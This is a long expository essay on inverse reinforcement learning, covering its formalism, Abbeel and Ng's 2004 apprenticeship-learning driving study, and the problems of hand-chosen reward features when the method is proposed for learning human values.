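# The assumptions behind inverse reinforcement learning, and which of them survive when it is used to learn human values

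## What inverse reinforcement learning is, and how it came to be proposed for human values

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine learning methods that infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. A program observes a person, an animal or another machine and searches for the agent's reward function, which is a rule that gives a number to each state of the world, or to each pair of a state and an action. The agent tries to make the running total of these numbers as large as possible. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the programmer supplies the reward function, and the program has to find behaviour that scores well on it.

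Engineers first used IRL to teach robots and simulated vehicles from demonstrations by skilled people. From the mid-2010s, researchers concerned about AI safety proposed the same methods for the much larger task of learning what people value, so that AI systems can act on it. Before any learning began, the engineers could settle what the program should measure, how the surroundings respond to each action, who would demonstrate the task, and how well. Nobody can settle those things in the same way for human values. How much of the method still works without them depends on which assumption is involved and what the result is for.

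### The formal problem

Most of the literature describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts. Take a cyclist crossing a town. The states are the situations the cyclist can be in, say the street corners. The actions are the choices open at each corner: straight on, left, right. The transition probabilities give the chance of arriving in each next state after a particular action, so that a turn towards a level crossing might lead over the tracks nine times in ten and leave the cyclist waiting the tenth time. The reward function R puts a number on each state. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps off counts for 0.9¹⁰, about 35 per cent of its face value. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of

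R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where s₀, s₁ and s₂ are successive states. The word "Markov" marks a restriction: what happens next depends on the present state and action alone, whatever route the agent took to get there.

A policy specifies what an agent does in each state, or with what probability. Reinforcement learning derives a policy from a reward function, while IRL infers the reward function from a policy or from recorded stretches of behaviour. In the standard version, the researcher supplies everything else: the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and γ. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind* also states the problem informally. That statement requires measurements of the agent's behaviour in a variety of circumstances, but a model of the environment only "if available", whereas the formal version always requires the model.

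Behaviour alone never determines a single reward function, a problem known as reward ambiguity. A reward function that gives zero to every state makes all behaviour equally good, so it is consistent with whatever the demonstrator does. Infinitely many less trivial functions fit just as well.

Real demonstrators also slip. A learner that expected perfect choices could make no sense of a single wrong turn, so the usual remedy is a model called Boltzmann rationality, in which a person chooses better actions with exponentially higher probability:

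P(a|s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σₐ′ exp(βQ(s,a′))

The left side is the probability of action a in state s. Q(s,a) is the discounted total reward the agent can expect after taking a in s and acting well from then on. The sum in the denominator runs over all available actions, so the probabilities add up to one. The number β, zero or greater, measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose the cyclist has two routes, with Q-values of 2 and 1. At β = 0 the cyclist takes each route half the time. At β = 1 the cyclist takes the better route on about 73 per cent of trips, and at β = 5 on more than 99 per cent. As β grows without limit, the model approaches a perfect optimiser.

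Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, derive the formula by assuming an agent that maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. The weight on the bonus is 1/β, and their Q includes the bonuses the agent expects to collect later. Under this model, a cyclist whose reward was zero everywhere would pick directions at random, so purposeful behaviour rules out the all-zero reward. Cao and colleagues prove that a large family of other reward functions still fits the behaviour.

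The model also limits the kinds of mistakes a person can make. For any β above zero, the better of two actions always has the higher probability. Mistakes are random, and they become less likely the more reward they lose. The model cannot represent a person who reliably takes the worse option, so a learner that uses it will infer that the person prefers that option.

### From control theory to robotics

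The question is older than machine learning. In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether someone who observes an optimal control policy can recover the coefficients of the quadratic cost function behind it. Economists took up similar problems in the 1970s. Cao and colleagues cite 1978 work by Thomas Sargent that tried to find the proper wage by observing how demand for labour changed over time. They also cite Robert Lucas's 1976 critique, which explains why it is useful to infer the reward as well as record the behaviour. People's decision rules change with their circumstances, so a pattern that fits behaviour under one government policy can fail under the next. Predicting what people will do in a new setting therefore requires knowing what they want.

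Roboticists make a version of this argument. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) observe that even a slight change in the environment, such as a different level of noise in the effects of actions, will probably make a copied policy unusable, while the reward function still applies.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the problem for machine learning in 1998 in a three-page paper for a conference on learning theory, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Arora and Doshi report that he suggested using IRL to build computational models of human and animal behaviour, because such models are hard to specify by hand. Cao and colleagues credit him with recognising, also in 1998, that the reward is ambiguous because the problem has no unique solution.

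Two years later, Andrew Ng and Russell published the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), where they named two uses for them. One is to find the reward function that a natural system is optimising; course notes from McGill University (2024) give bee foraging and birdsong as examples. The other is apprenticeship learning, which uses demonstrations to learn a policy that performs about as well as the demonstrator's, whether or not the true reward is recovered.

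Their central result says exactly which reward functions fit a policy. Write P^π for the table of transition probabilities when the agent follows its policy π, P^a for the table when it takes some action a in every state, I for the identity matrix, and R for the list of rewards. Then π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

(P^π − P^a)(I − γP^π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every state. The expression is less forbidding than it looks. The product (I − γP^π)⁻¹R is the list of values of the states, meaning the discounted total an agent collects from each one if it follows π. Multiplying that list by P^π gives the average value of the state that comes next under the policy, and multiplying it by P^a gives the same for action a. So the condition requires that, wherever the agent stands, its own choice leads on average to a next state at least as valuable as any alternative would. If R is zero throughout,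 both sides of the comparison are zero and the condition holds trivially.

Ng and Russell proposed a rule of thumb for choosing among the many reward functions that fit the observed behaviour. It favours the function with the widest gap between the value of the demonstrator's action and that of the next-best one, added up over all states. It also penalises the total size of the rewards, so that most states end up with none. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* mentions that they allowed that other rules might also work. The rule makes the problem easy to solve by computer, but nothing in the observed behaviour shows that the demonstrator's real reward has the widest gap or the fewest non-zero entries. Two of their three algorithms need the demonstrator's entire policy. The third needs only a finite set of recorded trajectories, which is closer to what an observer of people could have.

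Ng and Russell knew that real behaviour would be messier, and *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Dong and Wang, 2024) recounts the problems they left open. The observer's measurements of the agent's actions may contain substantial noise. The agent's choices may also be noisy or suboptimal. The most serious problem is that the behaviour may be strongly inconsistent with optimality, in which case an algorithm that assumes the policy is optimal can return badly wrong estimates. For that case, the early work suggested that different reward functions might hold in different regions of the state space, even if no single one fits the whole. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* (Nguyen, Low and Jaillet, 2015) later turned this idea into an algorithm.

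Later researchers addressed these limits one at a time. Choi and Kim, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, extended Ng and Russell's algorithm to agents that cannot see the full state of their surroundings. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (2017) drops the assumption that the learner sees the demonstrator's behaviour without error. Work on imperfect demonstrators continues in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026). AI safety researchers would later raise doubts about human demonstrators that were already, in outline, among the open questions of 2000.

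The open questions mattered less in robotics. After a 2004 apprenticeship learning algorithm showed how to match a demonstrator without identifying the true reward, engineers applied IRL to helicopter flight, walking machines and simulated highway driving. Course slides from the University of Toronto describe how one group taught a four-legged robot to cross rough ground. The teachers had the robot walk straight across a fairly simple board, labelled the best foot placement at about 20 points, and marked the best path for the body, so they didn't have to choose every footstep in sequence, as a full demonstration would have required. The program learned weights for a reward function from those labels, then used a height map of terrain not used in training to plan a route across it. The group had a model of the robot's dynamics and teachers who could tell a good foothold from a bad one. They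 could also test the result without relying on a theory of the teachers' minds, by checking whether the robot could cross the new terrain.

### The proposal to learn human values

By the mid-2010s Russell was recommending IRL for a different purpose, learning human values for AI safety. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans, in a joint post on the method's weaknesses, say they are interested in it because researchers, "most notably" Russell, had proposed it for this purpose. Russell has condensed his view into three principles, which *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Bayesian IRL is one way to put the principles into practice. It starts with a probability for each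 candidate reward function and revises those probabilities as it observes what people do. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a later proposal, makes the person an active partner in the process.

Learning values from behaviour is attractive because people are bad at writing down what they want, and a small error in a written objective can lead a capable optimiser to a bad result. Machine learning is good at using data to pick one hypothesis out of a vast number, so it could be used to infer the objective instead. But someone still has to specify how to learn values from behaviour, including which of a person's inconsistent choices count as evidence of values and which count as lapses. An error there can do the same damage as an error in a hand-written objective, and it is harder to spot. This does not show that learning from behaviour is worse than writing values down, only that it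 leaves part of the original problem in place.

### Narrow and ambitious value learning

Researchers use "value learning" for two different aims. Narrow value learning seeks the goals of a limited task, such as driving to an address or keeping a warehouse in order. Ambitious value learning seeks a utility function that captures what people care about well enough for an AI system to optimise it more capably than any human could, and so make the world better for people than they could themselves. (A utility function here plays the role of a reward function, but its scores may depend on the whole course of events.) Much IRL work aims at imitation, which can at best match human performance. That is often enough for a narrow task, but the ambitious aim by definition requires more.

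Paul Christiano writes in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that a perfectly accurate model of human choices "will take us exactly to human mimicry and no farther." To do better than people, a system needs to know which of their choices were mistakes, so that it can choose differently. The model of error therefore determines which parts of human behaviour the system keeps and which it discards. Christiano thinks a simple model of error can be good enough for driving from A to B but not for designing a city. This seems right, because a driver's destination is rarely in doubt and most driving errors are small departures from a good path. City planners make errors in the same direction for decades, and a system has no flawless city to learn from.

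The same assumption can therefore be harmless when a system only imitates a person and ruinous when it optimises the reward it has inferred. For example, someone might leave letters from the hospital unopened, week after week. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality treats the most frequent choice as the most valued one, so it infers that this person prefers not to know. A system that only imitates the person would also leave the letters unopened, which makes the person no worse off, but one that optimises the inferred reward may stop the letters from arriving. More data would not help much. Discussions of ambitious value learning often assume that the learner has unlimited computing power and unlimited observations, including of how the person would behave in any simulated situation, with fake memories if needed. The person may well leave the letters unopened in the simulations too,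 and the learner would still need another source of information to tell whether that is a mistake.

Strong optimisation also leads a system into situations that no demonstration covers. Two reward functions can produce identical driving on every road in the training data, but different behaviour once the machine has options the driver never had. The difference doesn't matter for a robot that stays on those roads.

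A learned utility function need not be perfect to be useful, and one that is close to right might still lead to a very good future, but how close it must be is disputed. Any model of human behaviour will be misspecified to some degree, meaning that the model the learner assumes will not fully match the process that produced the data. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) allows a possible exception only for "certain very narrow domains", and raises the question of whether a model must be highly accurate to support sound inferences or only roughly so. An engineer can test a walking robot and try again if it falls. There may be no second attempt with a system that already acts on its model of human values, and does so more capably than the people who might correct it.

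## What a driving study of 2004 gave its algorithm in advance

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004), two computer scientists at Stanford, presented an algorithm that let engineers match a demonstrator without identifying the true reward, and tested it on a simulated highway. They could drive competently but did not believe they could write down a reward function for driving well. A driver keeps a safe distance, stays away from the curb and from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. A reward function would need an exact weight for each of these. In practice, engineers adjust the weights by hand until the machine behaves as they want, and Abbeel and Ng thought this was holding back the use of reinforcement learning on robots.

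It is much easier to show someone how to drive. But copying the demonstrator's path would not work on a highway, because the traffic differs on every trip, so Abbeel and Ng looked for the reward behind the driving. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a related weakness of copied policies, whose small errors accumulate and lead the machine into situations the demonstrations never covered, where it performs badly. Abbeel and Ng's study is small enough that we can see where each assumption enters.

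### Feature expectations

A feature is a measured property of a state. "In the right lane", for instance, equals 1 when the car is there and 0 when it isn't. Abbeel and Ng write φ(s) for the list of all k features of a state s, each between 0 and 1, and assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

The learner knows the features but not their weights w, whose absolute values add up to at most 1. This limit does not change which policies can be best, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged.

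The value of a policy π is again an average discounted total, and when the reward is a weighted sum, the weights can move outside the average:

E[Σₜ γᵗR(sₜ)] = E[Σₜ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)] = w·E[Σₜ γᵗφ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π)

Σₜ adds up all time steps from 0 onwards, and E averages over randomness in the traffic and the policy. The last term, μ(π), is a list of k numbers called the policy's feature expectations. Each number is the discounted total of one feature that the policy collects on average. Nothing else about a policy affects its value, so two drivers with the same feature expectations earn the same reward on average whatever the weights are, even if they never make the same move at the same moment.

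Near matches are almost as good. Let μ_E stand for the demonstrator's feature expectations, and suppose the learner finds a policy π̃ whose own list lies within a distance ε of them. Then, for every admissible w,

|w·μ(π̃) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε

The double bars with a subscript 2 denote ordinary (Euclidean) length. The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the dot product of two lists of numbers never exceeds the product of their lengths. The second step holds because a list whose absolute values add up to at most 1 has a Euclidean length of at most 1.

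With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and two features, driving in the right lane and colliding, a car that never leaves the right lane collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10, on the lane feature. If the demonstrator's feature expectations are (7, 0) and the learner's are (6.9, 0.05), they are about 0.11 apart. With true weights of 0.5 for the lane and −0.5 for collisions, the demonstrator scores 3.5 and the learner 3.425. With weights of −0.2 and 0.8, which reward collisions, the scores are −1.4 and −1.34. The gap is below 0.11 in both cases. The learner can therefore match the demonstrator's performance without any information about the weights w, and for the same reason a good match leaves w largely undetermined.

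Syed and Schapire point out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* that the bound keeps the learner's performance close to the demonstrator's, even when the demonstrator performs badly.

### The loop

To find a policy with the right feature expectations, the algorithm alternates between guessing a reward and solving for the behaviour that maximises it:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
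2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, on which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. Call that margin t.
3. If t is no larger than ε, stop.
4. Otherwise use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the reward that these weights define.
5. Compute the new policy's feature expectations, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

Suppose the starting policy wanders off the road. The demonstrator outperforms it most clearly under weights that penalise leaving the road, so the next policy stays on the road but may hit other cars. Step 2 then puts more weight on avoiding collisions. The process repeats until no weights make the demonstrator clearly better than every policy in the collection.

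Step 2 can be read geometrically. Each policy's feature expectations are a point in k-dimensional space, and the algorithm searches for the flat surface that separates the demonstrator's point from all the others by the widest margin. Support vector machines, a standard tool for sorting data into two classes, solve the same problem. Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler "projection" version that doesn't need a support vector machine solver. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Paul Christiano builds on the resemblance to classifiers by treating the guessed reward as a test for telling the human from the machine, and the new policy as an attempt to pass it.

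Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, explains why the policies enter one at a time. An optimal demonstrator does at least as well as every possible policy, but the number of comparisons this involves is exponential, far too many to write down. Procedures that add the comparisons gradually carry no general guarantee of finishing in reasonable time. Abbeel and Ng prove one for theirs. The number of rounds is at most proportional to

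k/((1−γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1−γ)ε))

so doubling the number of features somewhat more than doubles it, and halving the permitted error somewhat more than quadruples it.

When the loop stops, it leaves a collection of policies. For any admissible weights, at least one of them performs no more than ε worse than the demonstrator, but which one depends on the true weights, which are still unknown. Abbeel and Ng offer two solutions. The designer can examine the policies and pick one that performs acceptably, and a small refinement limits the number to examine to k + 1. Alternatively, the algorithm can draw a policy at random at the start of each trip and follow it to the end, with the probabilities set so that the average is close to μ_E.

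Only the mixture has the guarantee for all weights at once, and it can behave oddly. For example, a demonstrator who spends half of every trip in the left lane and half in the right has much the same feature expectations as a mixture that picks one lane at random before each trip and stays in it. If lane position is the only feature, nothing in the algorithm favors one behavior over the other.

### The experiments

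Abbeel and Ng first tested the algorithm on a simulated grid of 128 by 128 cells. An agent moved around the grid, and 30 per cent of its moves failed and sent it in a random direction. The grid was divided into 64 blocks, each with its own feature, and roughly one block in ten carried a reward. The algorithm had no access to the rewards, but the experimenters knew them and could score every policy. After a few demonstrations, the learned policy scored close to the demonstrator. A program that copied the demonstrator's action in every cell where it had observed one, and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more demonstrations. When the experimenters gave the algorithm the locations of the rewarded blocks, but not the sizes of the rewards, it needed even fewer demonstrations than before.

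The driving experiment had no known correct answer to check its results against. The simulated car travels at a fixed 25 metres per second (56 mph), faster than all the other traffic. It has five actions: steer into one of three lanes, or drive alongside the road on the left or the right. Because it can't brake, it sometimes has to leave the road to avoid a crash. Five of the 15 features record which of these positions the car is in. The other ten record the distance to the closest car in the same lane, rounded to the nearest car length, with zero meaning a collision.

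One author drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the simulator took ten samples a second, or 1,200 per style. The "nice" style avoids collisions above all and prefers the right lane to the middle, the middle to the left, and any lane to the grass. The "nasty" style hits as many cars as possible. A third style keeps to the right lane and swerves off the road to avoid cars, a fourth drives beside the road and comes back onto it to hit them, and the last stays in the middle lane and ignores other cars. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds on each style, and then a policy was chosen by eye. Some of the results for three of the styles follow.

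| Style | | Collision | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | Demonstrator | 0.0000 | 0.1325 | 0.2033 | 0.5983 | 0.0658 |
| | Learned policy | 0.0001 | 0.0904 | 0.2287 | 0.6041 | 0.0764 |
| | Weight | −0.0767 | 0.0077 | 0.0078 | 0.0318 | −0.0035 |
| Nasty | Demonstrator | 0.1167 | 0.0633 | 0.4667 | 0.4700 | 0.0000 |
| | Learned policy | 0.1332 | 0.1045 | 0.3196 | 0.5759 | 0.0000 |
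| | Weight | 0.2340 | 0.0092 | 0.0487 | 0.0576 | −0.0056 |
| Middle lane | Demonstrator | 0.0600 | 0.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| | Learned policy | 0.0542 | 0.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| | Weight | 0.0094 | −0.2765 | 0.8126 | −0.5099 | −0.0154 |

The demonstrator's figures are shares of the 1,200 samples: the nice driver spent 718 of them in the right lane, a share of 0.5983. The learned nice policy comes close on every feature. The learned nasty policy matches its demonstrator less closely. It is in collision slightly more often, but it spends 32 per cent of its time in the middle lane, against the demonstrator's 47. The difference hardly matters if the driver cared only about hitting cars, but would be a large shortfall if the driver cared about the middle lane. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its guarantee covers the mixture of policies and not a single policy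 picked by eye.

Abbeel and Ng say only that the learned weights generally make intuitive sense, and mostly they do. Collisions get a negative weight in the nice style, a large positive weight in the nasty style, and a weight near zero in the style that ignores other cars. But the weights learned from the nice driver are nearly equal for the left and middle lanes, even though that driver preferred the middle lane.

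Abbeel and Ng report that the algorithm could "qualitatively" mimic the driving style in every case. They could not measure its performance on the true reward, because nobody had specified one. Their evidence is the table, a set of videos and their own judgement. That seems adequate for five styles that anyone can tell apart at a glance, but it would be weak evidence for a claim about what the driver wanted.

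The theory asks for far more data than the experiment used. Abbeel and Ng prove that m demonstrations suffice if

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ)

where δ is the probability of failure that one is willing to accept. With 15 features, a 5 per cent chance of failure and an error of a tenth of the largest possible total reward, this comes to about 19,000 demonstrations, and the number climbs with every feature added. They used one per style. The formula covers the worst case, and two minutes of steady traffic repeat the same few situations many times over, which probably explains why one was enough.

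### What came from outside

Of everything the algorithm was given in advance, the features narrowed the problem most. In the gridworld, they reduced it from 16,384 unknown rewards, one per cell, to 64 unknown weights. On the highway there were 15 weights, and the choice of features had already settled that only lanes and nearby cars could matter to the driver. In a footnote, Abbeel and Ng concede that the reward function may be easy to state in English, since the true reward in driving is perhaps our "personal happiness". The practical problem, they add, is to express happiness as a function of the states, so that an algorithm can use it. The experiment avoided that problem by starting from lane positions and car lengths.

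If the true reward is not quite a weighted sum of the features, the result worsens only in proportion to the largest error in any state. That helps when the features are nearly right, but the learner cannot tell whether they are. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024) notes that nobody can generally ensure that the features are rich enough without privileged information. In *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, Junca and Leiva (2025) write that researchers still routinely use the 2004 framework, and that choosing its building blocks in advance can be far from trivial. Scale is less of an obstacle than it was. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe a Google Maps system that learned a reward with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips. It improved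 route quality by 16 to 24 per cent, though learning what people want from a route is still a narrow task.

The simulator supplied the transition probabilities, an exact record of every state, and a place to run the car 30 times safely. The algorithm therefore didn't have to learn how traffic behaves by watching one person drive. Syed and Schapire sketch the case where the transitions must be learned from demonstrations. The number of demonstrations their proof requires then grows with the cube of the number of states, which for the 128 by 128 grid is about 4.4 trillion. No real learner would need nearly that many, but when the transitions are known, the bound doesn't depend on the number of states at all, a point Ge emphasises in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides on the paper. Real machines don't come with an exact simulator. According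 to a Stanford University page about Abbeel and Ng's later robotics work, accurate models of complex tasks can be extremely difficult to build, and a policy learned on a poor model often works in simulation but fails in real life.

Step 4 of the loop also assumes that the solver can do whatever the demonstrator does. Christiano gives the example of a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star and the machine can't learn how. Collecting stars is then what most clearly distinguishes the human's play from the machine's, so the guessed reward favours it. The machine may chase stars it will never reach and score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score in other ways. The assumption held in the driving study, where the highway task had only five actions and no brakes, and the solver could do everything the driver could.

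Whether the driver had to be skilled depends on what one wants from the result. Parr lists an optimal demonstrator among the assumptions. Abbeel and Ng say that it may help to imagine one but that they do not require it, and their proof supports this because it compares the learner only with the demonstrator. A clumsy driver would have produced an equally valid guarantee, but only of clumsy driving. Because the driver chose a style beforehand and could carry it out, Abbeel and Ng did not need a theory of mistakes to tell whether a collision was intended.

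The study also had only one driver, who showed one style at a time. If Abbeel and Ng had pooled the nice and nasty recordings, the averaged target would have been a car in collision about 6 per cent of the time, which suits neither style. Averaging within a single recording also relies on the weights w staying constant throughout it, and the algorithm assumes that they will still apply when the learned policy takes over.

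The definition of μ includes the discount factor γ, which sets how heavily the driver discounts the future, so the algorithm needs a value for γ before it can compute the target. In the gridworld, Abbeel and Ng set γ to 0.99, which made the agent look ahead about as far as the grid is wide. Because they fixed γ in advance, they never had to infer from the driving whether someone who takes a risk is impatient or doesn't mind the danger.

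Finally, the experimenters decided that the algorithm would succeed if it could reproduce any driving style they showed it, so a nasty policy that was in collision 13 per cent of the time was a good result. Syed and Schapire built a similar simulator and had a "bad" driver go slowly, aim for other cars and leave the road. The 2004 algorithm reproduced that driver's 2.23 collisions per second exactly, which they presented as a defect. Their own algorithm also requires the engineer to specify whether each feature is good or bad. In this case, speed was good, and collisions and leaving the road were bad. With that information, it learned from the same driver to hit nobody. When it was given no driver at all, it produced a car that went as fast as it could without risking a crash or leaving the road, using only what the people who wrote its features had told it about good driving.

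## Reward features chosen by hand

Whoever writes the feature list decides what an algorithm like the 2004 one can learn and roughly how much data it needs. Abbeel and Ng's bound on the number of demonstrations, 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ), depends on the number of features k but not on the number of states, because the learner only has to estimate k averages, the driver's feature expectations, from a sample. According to slides from the University of Toronto, the number of demonstrations needed doesn't depend on the complexity of the demonstrator's policy either.

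Abbeel and Ng's proof requires every average to be accurate to within ε/(2√k), which keeps the combined error below ε/2. Each average must therefore be more precise when the list of features is longer. Halving an error takes four times the data, so the √k in the error limit becomes a factor of k in the bound. The logarithm accounts for the risk that any one of the k estimates is badly off. With ε(1−γ) = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the values used for the earlier figure of 19,000, the bound grows with k as follows.

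| Number of features | Demonstrations that suffice |
|---|---|
| 15 (the driving study) | about 19,000 |
| 64 (the gridworld, one per block) | about 100,000 |
| 1,000 | about 2.1 million |
| 16,384 (the gridworld, one per cell) | about 44 million |

The larger numbers show how quickly the guarantee requires more demonstrations as the list of features grows, though in practice one demonstration per driving style was enough. Abbeel and Ng note that with a separate feature for each pair of a state and an action, the learner can represent any reward function. But it then can't apply what it learns about one pair to another, which is the main reason to use a short list.

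### When the list leaves something out

Suppose the true reward is w·φ(s) + r(s), where r(s) is the part that no weighting of the listed features can express. The learner's shortfall grows at most in proportion to the largest size of r(s) in any state, and the constant is easy to work out. At any step, the missing part can favour the demonstrator over the learner by at most twice its largest size. Over a whole trip, that adds up to at most

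2 · max|r(s)| / (1 − γ)

on top of the permitted error ε. With γ = 0.9 and rewards no larger than 1, the highest possible total is 10. If r(s) never exceeds 0.01, the omission costs at most 0.2. If it can reach 0.5, the limit is 10, and the theorem no longer promises anything useful.

The 15 features leave out glare and rough road surfaces, which a highway driver may dislike, but these matter little compared with collisions. The omissions can matter more for a machine that learns to help in a care home by observing a good nurse. Suppose its features record whether meals arrive on time, whether residents take their medicine and whether anyone falls. If the residents care most about how the nurse talks to them, r(s) is most of the reward, and the machine can match the nurse on every listed feature without speaking kindly to anyone.

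Matching at least stops at the demonstrator's level, but a system that maximises an incomplete reward keeps going. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a world with limited resources, where the reward function covers only some of the attributes a person cares about. It gives necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimising any such reward indefinitely drives the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. This can happen because resources are limited, so the machine can gain a little more of what the reward covers by taking from what it omits. In the care home, it might cut out conversation to serve meals faster. The outcome improves in the model if the reward can refer to the full state, or if the person can revise it over time.

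### Noticing that something is missing

A designer usually writes a reward function with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so when the robot encounters some, its reward function gives it no reason to go around.

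Their method treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted. It assumes that she is more likely to write a reward the better the resulting behaviour serves her true aims in the environment she had in mind:

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

Here w̃ stands for the weights she wrote, w* for the weights she meant, and φ̃ for the feature totals that a robot following w̃ collects on average in the training environment. The number β measures how good she is at designing rewards. The training environment has no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero and the true weight on lava has no effect on the probability. A heavy penalty for lava and a large bonus for it explain the written reward equally well.

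The robot then plans cautiously by drawing a sample of weights consistent with the evidence, scoring each step of a possible path by whichever weights give it the lowest reward, and taking the path with the best total. Since some of the sampled weights penalise lava heavily, it goes around the lava. Exact inference about the weights would require solving a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it. In one version, the robot runs ordinary IRL as if it had received β demonstrations with feature totals φ̃.

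In their first tests on small grid maps, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the robot a feature for lava, but training could not determine its weight. They left that feature out of the harder tests. Each type of terrain instead produced 50 noisy measurements, and the designer fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of the familiar types. They found that the robot still avoided lava, because lava produced unfamiliar measurements. All methods did much worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label every cell as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had to put lava into one of these categories, and sometimes labelled it a target.

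The method can handle a feature that nobody listed if the feature affects the robot's measurements and at least one candidate reward function is reasonably close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. That is tolerable for a robot crossing a field, but a system meant to improve people's lives in new ways would run into the problem constantly. They expect that such a system will need to ask the designer questions.

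Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, look for signs of a missing feature in the person's behaviour. Engineers usually fix β, the reliability parameter in the Boltzmann model, before learning starts, but here the robot infers it together with the feature weights. β comes out high if some weighting of the features makes the behaviour look sensible, and low if none does. The robot treats a low β as a sign that the person cares about something it has no feature for.

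Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for efficient movement, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When the participants tried to protect the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right feature. The robot had no feature for distance from a person's body, and its confidence was consistently low when participants tried to keep the cup away from themselves.

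The robot can use the same idea when someone pushes it during a task. It compares the push with the smallest push that would have changed its features by the same amount. If its only feature is height above the table and someone pushes mostly sideways, the push is much larger than the change in height required, so the robot hardly changes its weights. In a further study with twelve participants, this method reduced errors when the corrections concerned a feature the robot lacked, and did no harm when they concerned one it had.

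The check fails when a listed feature happens to explain the behaviour. When the participants were in a different position, some of the paths that kept the cup away from them also kept it away from the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that the laptop was the reason. Bobu and colleagues regard this as a fundamental limit, because the more reward functions a robot has to choose from, the more likely it is that a wrong one will fit. Making the list very long to avoid omissions therefore makes any remaining omissions harder to detect.

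Their method also can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose. The person who leaves letters from the hospital unopened would look careless to a learner that has features only for health. This person may value peace of mind, which isn't on the list, or may be making a mistake, and β would be equally low in either case. A low β also doesn't show which feature is missing. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), an earlier paper on the same idea, describes identifying the missing feature as the ideal, but warns that a single correction is very little data for choosing among all the features it could be.

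### Learning the features

Other researchers have tried to make the program do more of the engineer's work. In 2011, Levine, Koltun and Popović dropped the requirement that the reward be a weighted sum in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*. They used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that here gives similar rewards to states with similar features. Their program learns how much each feature should count toward similarity, and can learn to ignore some features entirely.

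Levine and colleagues tested the Gaussian process on a driver who goes fast but slows down near police cars. A weighted sum of "driving fast" and "police nearby" cannot express this preference, because it gives driving fast the same benefit whether or not police are nearby. An engineer who thought of the exception could add a third feature for driving fast near police. The Gaussian process learned the exception from the demonstrations. In separate tests on a grid, irrelevant features also harmed its results less than those of earlier methods. Levine and colleagues still had to supply the distance to the nearest car of each type, including police cars.

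Markus Wulfmeier and colleagues (2015) and Chelsea Finn and colleagues (2016) used neural networks to compute rewards directly from the raw state. This removed the need for a feature list but required more data. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who moves a cup around a laptop. The movement could reflect a wish to avoid the laptop, a wish to keep the cup upright, or a liking for curved paths. A flexible network can represent all these explanations, so it needs many varied demonstrations to rule out the wrong ones. The reward it learns may not generalise to states far from any demonstration.

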